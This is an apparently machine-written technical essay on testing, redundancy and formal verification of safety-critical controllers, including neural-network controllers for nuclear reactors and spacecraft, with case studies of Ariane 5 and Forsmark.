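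ONR also expects engineers to draw the tests at random from the situations the system will meet, in proportion to how often each will occur. Each test has to start with the system in the same state, so that no result affects the next. The testers need an oracle, which is a reliable way to decide whether each response was correct.

Testing for a controller that runs continuously is measured in hours of operation. If the controller fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5 per cent gives T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running at the same time would need 340 years. Even ONR's modest target of one failure in ten years would take 30 failure-free years to demonstrate on a single unit.

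The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts statistical testing only for functions that act on demand. A continuous controller's operation is hard to divide into independent tests, because each command changes the next measurement. A spacecraft's landing is easier to treat as a single demand, but showing a 99 per cent chance of success with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 landings without a loss. No space agency will land the same design that often, so engineers have to rely on simulated landings instead.

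### Why testing cannot show the lowest failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail in one out of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. A single failure gives only a poor estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

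Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by correcting each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

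Littlewood and Strigini show the same effect in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining bugs cause failures less often, and correcting each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

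Running several versions of a program side by side does not avoid the problem, because testers still have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume that the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

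Systems that take inputs less often are much quicker to test if engineers can run them faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for the same ten-hour target and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that takes an input a day. They warn that slow systems usually need more computing for each input, which reduces the advantage. The remaining advantage still favours using AI in the upper layers of a spacecraft's control stack, where a planner makes few decisions, although each test must simulate what follows from the plan.

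### Evidence from outside the tests

The calculations so far assume that nobody knows anything about the system except its test results. A Bayesian argument starts from an earlier belief and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the earlier belief by two numbers, *a* and *b*. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

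With a = 1 and b = 0, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), their formula for an observer who starts with no knowledge. After a thousand hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. When a = 1, b adds to the hours of testing. For an observer to give the system an even chance of surviving another million hours after a thousand-hour test, b must be 999,000, so almost all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

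A developer's past successes provide limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. If a method has produced *n* reliable systems in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system would still have a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

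In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested using evidence about how software was developed to support a claim that it has no bugs, rather than a claim about its failure rate. Good development practice aims to remove every bug, so it supports the first claim more directly. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a program has no bugs, and suppose it would fail on one demand in 1,000 if it had any. Its overall probability of failure is then 10⁻⁴, but the 90 per cent is difficult to justify.

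Mathematical proof could help to justify a reliability claim when the design is simple. Butler and a NASA colleague, Sally Johnson, argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. A protection system that compares a few readings with fixed limits is a good candidate. But a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. The Schiaparelli lander crashed even though its guidance software did what its specification required. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

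Another approach is to require less reliability from the software. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a British study group, found that the software reliability anyone can demonstrate is "quite modest" and recommended that no safety case depend on more. Sizewell B's designers had followed this principle by splitting the reliability target between two systems. The group did not believe extreme reliability claims based on two software systems failing independently, which is a good reason to build one of the two without computers.

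Aircraft regulators had a target for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but the guidance for airliner software set no numerical limit on errors, because no method could estimate them with enough confidence. The guidance relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice does not show that the software meets the target. Some engineers answer that assigning any probability to design errors is self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two development methods already requires a judgement about which one leads to fewer accidents, and that it is better to make that judgement openly.

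Sharing the target seems the soundest of these approaches for a reactor, because engineers can make the software's share small enough to demonstrate by testing. It is less useful for a planetary lander, which has little room for a second system that could finish the landing.

### What is different about a learned controller

The zero-failure formula applies however the software was produced, so a frozen neural network that handles 46,000 properly chosen demands without failure has the same bound on its failure probability as a hand-written program that does the same. The networks used for control are small and fast, so most of the computation in testing goes to simulating the machine they control.

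Evidence other than test results is much weaker for a neural network. ONR expects engineers to analyse the source code of its most critical class of system, but a network's code reveals little because its behaviour depends on the weights. The idea of perfect software is also hard to apply when no specification gives the right command for every input. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) describes a similar problem with planning programs, which may fail to produce and carry out a plan in time even after programmers have removed every bug.

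A learned controller therefore depends more heavily on testing than one with hand-written code. With a good simulator, a target of 10⁻² or 10⁻³ for the probability of failure on demand is achievable. If a design needs higher reliability than the network can provide, another system will have to supply it.

### Retraining and the earlier test record

Training a neural network further produces a new system, so the old test results no longer count in full. The training can change every weight, including those behind responses that were already correct. In conventional software, by contrast, programmers can trace which functions use a corrected line.

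Littlewood and Strigini raise the same concern about ordinary corrections. A correction can introduce a new error, which can make the system worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in the corrected version except to run it for a long time. EDF's engineers ran a fresh set of tests even after a much smaller modification, in which they adjusted the strain detector's settings but left its software alone. In Kuball's account, the detector had failed to raise an alarm for some changes just beyond its limit because it rounded one of its time settings down to the nearest five seconds.

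Results from earlier versions of a network are still evidence about the training method, within the limits of the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula. They may also support a stronger claim if engineers show that the new network behaves like the old one over most of its range.

The new tests have to be different from the old ones. If engineers add the failed cases to the training data and repeat the same tests, a pass may show only that the network has learned those cases. Frequent retraining makes this harder, because a team that retrains every week could not finish a 32-day test on a single rig before the network changed again.

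### How far simulated demands count

Faster computers have made it possible to run very large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted, rather than whether there are enough tests. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test a representative set of the real protection equipment. This avoids errors in modelling the controller, but the engineers still have to choose realistic inputs.

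No number of simulated tests can reveal failures that occur only under conditions the simulator omits. Suppose a sensor saturates in one of every 1,000 real demands, the simulator never reproduces this, and the network always fails when it happens. The network's true probability of failure per demand is then at least 10⁻³, even if it passes a million simulated tests. Schiaparelli's simulations had an omission of this kind.

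The measured probability of failure also depends on the mix of test conditions. For example, a network might fail on 10 per cent of descents with a saturated sensor and never fail otherwise. If saturation occurs in 0.1 per cent of the tests, the measured probability is about 10⁻⁴, the best figure that ONR accepts. If it occurs in 5 per cent of real descents, the true probability is 50 times higher. Engineers can estimate the right mix for a relay from years of plant records, but they have few or no records for a first landing on Mars.

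### Average reward and rare failures

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize its average reward, which can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a landing controller earns 100 points for a safe landing and none for a crash. A controller that crashes once in 1,000 landings averages 99.9 points, and one that crashes once in a million averages 99.9999. The first crashes a thousand times as often, but the difference in reward would be too small to see on a graph of training progress.

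A large penalty for crashing makes the difference more visible, but only if crashes occur during training. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that training takes thousands to millions of simulations, so a one-in-a-million failure may occur once or not at all. If the reward includes points for saving fuel, a network that cuts its margins can score better on average while crashing more often.

A perfect score in simulation is also limited evidence of reliability. If a network succeeds in all of 1,000 simulated runs, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 0.3 per cent, but only if the simulator and the mix of runs are realistic. That upper limit is 30 times ONR's best figure.

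Engineers can look for rare failures by testing the conditions most likely to cause them. EDF chooses tests for its plant equipment that target known weaknesses or difficult situations. Kuball points out that these tests do not give a probability of failure, because they do not reflect how often each situation occurs. A learned controller therefore needs random tests to estimate how often it fails, as well as targeted tests to find the conditions that make it fail.

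## Redundant controllers and the faults they share

When testers cannot show that one controller is reliable enough, engineers can install several and combine their outputs. This works well against parts that break at random but much less well against a mistake that every unit contains. The failure of several redundant units from one shared cause is called a common-cause failure.

### Voting

Nuclear designers follow the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work after any one of its components has failed. Two units can satisfy it if either can shut down the reactor alone, but then a false alarm from either also stops the plant. If shutdown requires both units, false shutdowns become rare, but one failed unit prevents shutdown. With three units, any two of which can trigger a shutdown, the system tolerates one failed unit or one false alarm. Duchac and Noël (2011),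 in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, describe such voting as common in reactor protection.

Suppose each of the three units fails on demand with probability p = 0.001, independently of the others. The system fails if two or three units fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is more than 300 times better than a single unit. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The shared part is 0.0001, and the independent part uses the remaining 0.0009:

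0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000102

The system is now only about a tenth as likely to fail as one unit, and nearly all of its failures are shared ones. Adding a fourth unit, with any two able to trigger a shutdown, would hardly help. The probability of failure from independent faults would fall to about 0.000000003, but the total would stay at 0.0001. Reducing the shared portion of each unit's failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help far more, lowering the total to about 0.000013.

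A controller that sends a torque or a rod position needs a different kind of vote, because healthy units may give slightly different numbers. The voter can take the middle value of three. If at most one unit is wrong, this value lies within the range of the correct values.

With only two units, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which unit is right. Knight and Leveson give two examples where detecting the disagreement was enough in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long, because the crew could land without it. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. A planetary lander has no comparable safe state, so it needs a third unit or some other way to tell which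 unit is right.

### Ariane 5: the backup failed first

The European rocket Ariane 5 measured its attitude and movement with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software. One ran alongside the other, ready to take over. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how both failed on the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the backup unit tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number exceeded 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit integer can hold, so the processor shut down. The active unit ran the same software and measured the same motion, and shut down for the same reason 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that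 had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up five times more slowly. The conversion belonged to an alignment routine that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing their values would stay within range.

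The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, because the designers were thinking of random hardware failures, after which a healthy backup could take over. The inquiry board observed that this rule had caused two healthy units to shut down, and it recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimates. Engineers had simulated the rocket's complete flight many times, but they used software models in place of the inertial units and never tested the real units against Ariane 5's trajectory. The board thought that including the real units in the simulations could have exposed the error.

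### Forsmark 1: half the backup power lost

The Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden had four separate trains of emergency power. Each had a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply meant to run without interruption. Any two trains could supply enough power for the worst accident the plant was designed to handle.

On 25 July 2006, a maintenance error caused a short circuit in the 400-kilovolt switchyard outside the plant. Duchac and Noël report that the circuit breakers opened later than designed, and that the generator voltage jumped to 118 per cent of normal. The surge spread into the plant and disabled two of the four battery-backed supplies. According to the European Nuclear Society, the protection in those two supplies disconnected the output side before the input side could react.

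The diesel generators should have covered the loss, but each one's speed control drew power from the battery-backed supply in the same train. The two trains that lost that supply also lost their diesel generators. The other two trains had the same weakness, and Duchac and Noël write that why they survived is not known. Staff restored power by hand after about 22 minutes, by which time the reactor had lost some of its cooling water.

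The event released no radioactivity, according to the Swedish regulator SKI's report *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). Nuclear Engineering International says the event still received a rating of two on the seven-level international scale because the emergency power had suffered a common-cause failure. Another plant of very similar design had already removed the link between the battery-backed supply and the diesel generator, but Forsmark's staff probably did not know this. An international task group set up after the event advised plants to have a way to power their cooling without electricity, such as steam.

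### Programs written separately

Ariane 5 might have survived if a different team had written the backup's software. N-version programming uses this idea. Separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system votes on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, the reliability calculations for voting apply to software errors too.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

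Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults affected more than one version, and students who had never met made the same mistakes.

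Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, who supported N-version programming, objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They said that their own experiment was more disciplined and had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested for independence. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs did, and it also found that failures were correlated.

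The reply convincingly defends Knight and Leveson's only claim, that the versions did not fail independently. Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer in their experiment. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and three versions voting together failed on 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the three together would have failed on close to 0.0001%.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding tools in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, against an expected 115. Many programs treated the smallest circle enclosing three points as the circle that passes through all three. Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of this came from outvoting a few bad programs. More than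 half of the single programs never failed, so careful selection might have achieved as much as voting.

### Why separate work leads to the same failures

Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers who analysed N-version programming in 1985, explained the correlation without assuming that programmers copy each other. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. For a randomly chosen input, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

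average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, so that the variance in difficulty is zero. Suppose no program ever fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and every program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each of the rest. One program's failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is a hundred times higher than if they failed independently.

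Littlewood and Miller extended this to programs developed by two different methods, A and B. The covariance of θ_A and θ_B then replaces the variance, and measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Choosing methods with different weaknesses can therefore improve reliability more than adding another team that works in the same way.

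### Measuring different quantities

Reactor designers apply this principle by triggering a shutdown from different physical quantities, an approach called functional diversity. A rise in power, for example, sends more neutrons to the detectors and heats the coolant. A designer can give one set of processors the neutron readings and another the temperatures and pressures, and run different software on each.

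Functional diversity would catch the drifting neutron detector described earlier, which showed 100 per cent when the true power was 111. Suppose the coolant warms by 30 degrees as it passes through the core at full power. If the flow stays the same, the warming is proportional to power, so at 111 per cent it is 33.3 degrees. A separate shutdown limit of 33 degrees on this warming would stop the reactor even though the neutron reading looked normal. Functional diversity also protects against an error in the specification, because the two sets of software have different specifications.

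The main limitation of monitoring different quantities is that some may respond too slowly. Heat takes longer to pass from the fuel into the coolant than neutrons take to reach a detector, so the coolant temperature may pass its limit too late in a very fast accident. Designers have to check that at least two quantities would pass their limits soon enough in each accident. Two sets of processors with different inputs can still fail together if they share a power supply, as the events at Forsmark suggest.

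The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires owners to consider shared failures in digital systems. Its 1993 policy told applicants to assess whether a system had enough diversity and to analyse each postulated common failure, according to an NRC presentation. In 2022, the agency's executive director asked for more flexibility. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use a risk analysis to justify their designs, even those without any diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change with edits on 25 May 2023, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control*.

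The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires applicants to analyse each postulated common failure, but the depth of the assessment depends on how much the system matters to risk. Applicants may use realistic calculations of the consequences, a risk analysis, or both. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) concerns failures caused by latent design defects. A wrong response learned in training seems to be such a defect, since every copy of the network has it from the start. An owner who put the same network in all channels of a protection system would therefore probably have to show what happens when they all fail together.

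### Radiation upsets

Radiation in space causes random faults, which identical copies handle well. Fast protons and heavier ions come from the Sun, from outside the solar system and from the belts of particles trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. When one passes through a chip, it leaves a trail of electric charge that can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This error, called a single-event upset, does no permanent damage, and rewriting the correct value repairs it. Some strikes instead cause a latch-up, a short circuit that lasts until the power is switched off and may destroy the chip.

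The effect on a neural network depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit changes it by 0.00000006, which has no practical effect. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can push the network's output to its limit or make it meaningless. Storing each weight as an 8-bit integer limits the damage, because one flipped bit can then shift the weight by at most half its range.

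Memory designers add error-correcting codes. A common code stores 8 check bits with every 64-bit word of data and can correct one flipped bit or detect two. The computer must also scrub the memory, which means regularly reading through it and correcting single errors before a second one occurs in the same word. The largest networks in the range that Hobbs and colleagues give have 1.3 million weights, which fill 650,000 words at 32 bits per weight. If each bit has a one in ten million chance of flipping each day, about five bits will flip daily. Without scrubbing, about two words would contain a double error after a year. Daily scrubbing reduces the expected number to about 0.006 a year.

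These codes protect stored data, but not a calculation in progress. For that, designers use triple redundancy, in which three circuits or processors do the same work and a voter takes the majority of each bit. This takes roughly three times the hardware and power. For slower tasks, one processor can run the network three times and compare the results. The results can be compared exactly because a frozen network performs the same operations every time, so fault-free runs on identical hardware should match bit for bit.

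Damage to a network's weights is also easier to detect if the weights are frozen. Engineers can compute a checksum of the weights before launch, and the spacecraft can recompute it in orbit and reload the weights from a protected copy if the two checksums differ. If the network keeps learning on board, its weights change in normal operation, so the checksum from the ground would no longer reveal damage.

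### Ensembles of neural networks

None of these protections corrects a learned error. If a network responds badly to a saturated sensor, three exact copies will all respond the same way, and voting will not detect the error. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) raises this problem and suggests using an ensemble, a group of networks with different architectures, training data or starting weights. The aim is for the networks to make independent errors, but measurements show that they often do not.

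Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to test networks that find objects in camera images. In one setup they gave one network the views from several cameras, and in the other they gave several different networks the same view. The table shows the average share of detections that every member of the group got wrong, counting both missed objects and false sightings.

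| Members | One network, different cameras | Different networks, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Using different networks helped more than using different views, but in both cases the errors were still far from independent. If five networks each erred independently 19.4 per cent of the time, all five would be wrong together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Similar designs shared the most errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong in 15.6 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent for the best pair of dissimilar networks.

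These percentages also assume a voter that picks the right answer whenever any member has it. In practice, accepting objects that at least half of the networks reported gave a standard accuracy score of 0.609 with four networks but only 0.559 with five, which is below the best single network's 0.588. The study concerns vision, where error rates are much higher than would be acceptable in a controller, so its numbers do not apply to spacecraft or reactors. But there is little reason to expect control networks trained in the same simulator to be more independent.

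Research on language models has also found correlated errors. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites experiments in which such errors limited the gains from majority voting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that also held for controllers, better training would make each network more reliable but reduce the benefit of having several.

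An ensemble may still be useful as an alarm. When its members disagree strongly, at least one is wrong, and the spacecraft can switch to a simpler controller. Agreement is weaker evidence that the members are right, because they may all have missed the same thing.

### Why the backup should be of a different kind

A simple rule-based controller is usually a better backup for a network than another network. Its errors come from an engineer's assumptions rather than from training data, so the two are less likely to fail in the same situations; in Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance should be smaller. The rule-based controller may also only have to point the solar panels at the Sun or insert the control rods, which makes it easier to inspect and test. Engineers can establish its reliability separately from the network's.

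Suppose the network fails on one demand in 100 and the backup on one in 1,000. If they fail independently, and the monitor that switches between them works, both fail on one demand in 100,000. If 10 per cent of the backup's failures occur in situations where the network always fails too, both fail on about one demand in 9,000. The network's other failures then add little to the joint failure rate, and reducing the overlap matters more than improving either controller.

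Many of the faults that redundant controllers share may come from outside them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that using different models in a group of AI systems does not help if they all receive the same faulty data. DART's collision avoidance failed because it relied on faulty data, and a rule-based backup would also have failed without its own distance sensor.

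## What can be checked before a controller is used

Identical copies of a network share its learned errors, so engineers have to find those errors before the network takes control. With conventional software, they rely on written requirements traced to lines of code, tests that run every part of the code, output that repeats exactly, and a known limit on running time. A neural network with fixed weights still gives repeatable output in a predictable time, but tracing requirements to its code and testing every part of that code reveal very little about it. Engineers can prove some of its properties mathematically, but only for small problems over short periods. For everything else, they depend on closed-loop tests, in which each command affects the next measurement.

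### Requirements and code coverage

Suppose one requirement is that the controller must abort an engine burn if the attitude error exceeds 10 degrees. A programmer writes this as a comparison on a particular line of code, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and its tests. The reviewer can also trace lines of code back to requirements. A line with no matching requirement may be left over from an earlier design, like the alignment routine that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4.

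Engineers can trace a neural network's requirements to the reward function, the training scenarios and the tests of the finished controller, but not to particular weights. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether some weights produce behaviour outside those requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. The simplest version counts the lines they run. Stricter versions require the tests to produce both outcomes of every decision, and to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never run a line, either a test is missing or the line is unnecessary.

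A neural network runs as a short loop of multiplications and additions, and almost any input executes all of that code. One test can therefore give full code coverage of a spacecraft docking controller without showing whether the craft brakes in time.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, somewhat like a branch in a program. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network acts as one linear formula, and testers could count the patterns they have covered. But a single layer of 64 units with four inputs can divide the input space into as many as 679,121 regions, each with its own pattern, and further layers can add many more. A passing test in one region also does not show that the network's commands are safe throughout that region.

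European space agencies and companies write their common standards through a body called ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that the existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems. A neural network is also deterministic once its weights are frozen, so the main difficulty is that requirements cannot be traced to those weights. ESA is funding a project on verification methods for machine learning, but none of its three trial cases, which cover fault detection in telemetry, navigation by camera and Earth observation, is a controller.

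### Repeatable output and running time

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. A processor that adds in a fixed order makes the same rounding errors every time. Graphics processors often split a sum among many units and combine the parts in a varying order, so engineers who need exact repeatability must fix that order too.

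The running time of a small network is easy to estimate from the number of multiplications it performs. With four inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs, it needs 4 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 2 = 67,072 multiplications for every command. A 100-megahertz processor that spends ten cycles on each multiplication takes about 7 milliseconds per command. The largest networks in the range that Hobbs and colleagues give would take about 130 milliseconds, which is fast enough for one command a second but too slow for ten. Memory delays and other tasks cause some variation, so engineers measure the time on the flight processor and leave a margin.

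An online optimiser is harder to bound. It uses a model of the machine to search for the best series of commands over the next few seconds or minutes, sends the first command, and repeats the search at the next step. The search improves a trial solution until the error is small enough. If each round multiplies the error by ρ, reducing the error a thousandfold takes

n = ln(0.001) / ln(ρ)

rounds. That is 10 rounds for ρ = 0.5 and 66 for ρ = 0.9. The value of ρ depends on the problem, and a craft close to several limits at once may present a slow one just when it needs a quick answer. Engineers can stop the search at a deadline, but the unfinished solution may break a limit that the finished one would have respected. For some types of problem they can prove a maximum number of rounds, though it may be far above the usual number.

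A network can avoid the search by learning its result in advance. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) describes a docking controller that makes one forward and one backward pass through a network at every step, which takes 10.74 milliseconds. The computationally demanding optimisation happens during training, when delays do no harm.

Large generative models, such as language models, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token uses most or all of the weights. A model with 7 billion weights does about 100,000 times as many multiplications per token as the small network above does per command. For a reply of 100 tokens, the ratio is about ten million. Reply length also varies. Engineers can cap it to limit the running time, but the model may then reach the cap before it has produced a complete command. Many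 such models also choose tokens partly at random, which engineers have to switch off to get repeatable output.

### Freezing the weights

Engineers normally freeze the weights before use, because a test result or proof applies only to the weights they examined.

If a controller adjusted its weights once a second during operation, it would run 86,400 different versions of its network in a day, all of them untested. Its response to a measurement would also depend on all its earlier inputs. To reproduce a failure on the ground, engineers would need the exact weights from that moment, about 5 megabytes of data for a network with 1.3 million weights. The controller might also learn from a faulty sensor and continue to respond incorrectly after the sensor recovered.

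Hobbs and colleagues expect a gradual change in how controllers are trained. At present, all training happens before launch. Next, engineers may keep training on the ground with new flight data and occasionally send up revised weights. They can repeat their tests before each update. Training on board may follow, and safety would then depend heavily on monitors that watch the controller as it runs. Hobbs and colleagues say nobody has yet established concrete steps for verifying such systems.

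A more limited kind of adaptation may be possible sooner. Engineers could let the controller adjust a few numbers within fixed ranges, and check it for every value in those ranges by treating each number as an extra input to the analysis. Conventional software already adapts this way. Engineers would need to choose the ranges carefully, because a wrong value for one such number, the gyro bias, led to the loss of the Hitomi satellite.

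### Proving a property for every input

Testing covers one input at a time, while formal verification aims to prove something about every input in a range. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that industry relies on sampling because it works on large systems, although it can't give a formal guarantee.

One approach is constraint solving. The engineer writes the network as a set of equations and asks a solver for an input that breaks the requirement. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds throughout the range. A ReLU unit with input z and output y needs a yes-or-no variable d, which is 1 when the unit is on:

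y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·d, y ≤ z + M·(1 − d)

Here M is a number larger than the absolute value of z can ever be. The conditions force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of possible patterns, so 50 such units allow about 10^15 patterns. Solvers can eliminate many patterns at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of these units.

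The other approach is bound propagation. The program starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit in turn until it reaches the output. This is fast, but the ranges can be much too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the calculation does not track that both depend on the same x, so it combines the largest value of one with the smallest value of the other. The resulting range contains the right answer but is too wide to prove that the difference stays below 0.1.

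Better tools carry linear formulas in x instead of plain ranges. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, and x − x gives exactly 0. If x can lie between −1 and 1, the function bends at zero, and the tool encloses it between two straight lines:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

If the tool bounds the two terms separately, their difference now lies between −1/2 and 1/2, a range half as wide as the interval result. Splitting the range at zero makes the bounds exact, because the function is a straight line on each side. This combination of splitting and bounding, called branch and bound, is the basis of the leading tools. Its weakness is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

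### How slack grows in a loop

A controller's output changes the next measurement, so a proof about its behaviour over time has to pass through the network again at every step. Suppose a network has learned to output half of x, and the machine subtracts this output from x:

next x = x − x/2

If x starts between 0 and 1 and each step replaces it with x − 0.5x, its value halves every step. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated, so it calculates a range of −0.5 to 1 after one step and −1 to 1.25 after two. The calculated range becomes 50% wider at each step. After 40 steps it is about 11 million wide, while the true range is less than a trillionth wide.

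The shape of the range can also make it larger than necessary. If a square of possible states turns by 45 degrees, the upright box that encloses it has twice the area. If each new box is turned and enclosed in the same way, ten turns multiply the area by 1,024, although the real set of states has not grown.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce the first kind of slack by carrying linear formulas from step to step, so later states remain tied to the starting state. Their tool still reports its results as upright boxes, which they think is why CORA, an older tool that uses more flexible shapes, gave tighter results on problems in which a vehicle turns.

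Programs that check a network by itself avoid this repeated growth and can handle much larger networks. The 2025 edition of an annual competition for such programs included networks with up to 68 million parameters, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its benchmark on the stability of neural controllers had only 275 parameters. Checking a network by itself can show that it never commands full thrust towards a nearby target, but not that the spacecraft will slow down in time.

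### The largest control problems verified so far

Another annual competition covers networks in closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 test problems, and *Closing the Loop* reports results from six tools on a version of the previous year's set. The tools in that comparison analyse the system only at fixed time steps, whereas CORA's competition entry analysed continuous motion for the problems in the table.

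| Problem | State variables | Period covered | CORA, continuous time | Six tools, fixed time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 seconds | Proved | Proved by three |
| Quadrotor (four-rotor drone) | 12 | 5 seconds | Proved | Proved by none |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Disproved | Requirement does not hold |
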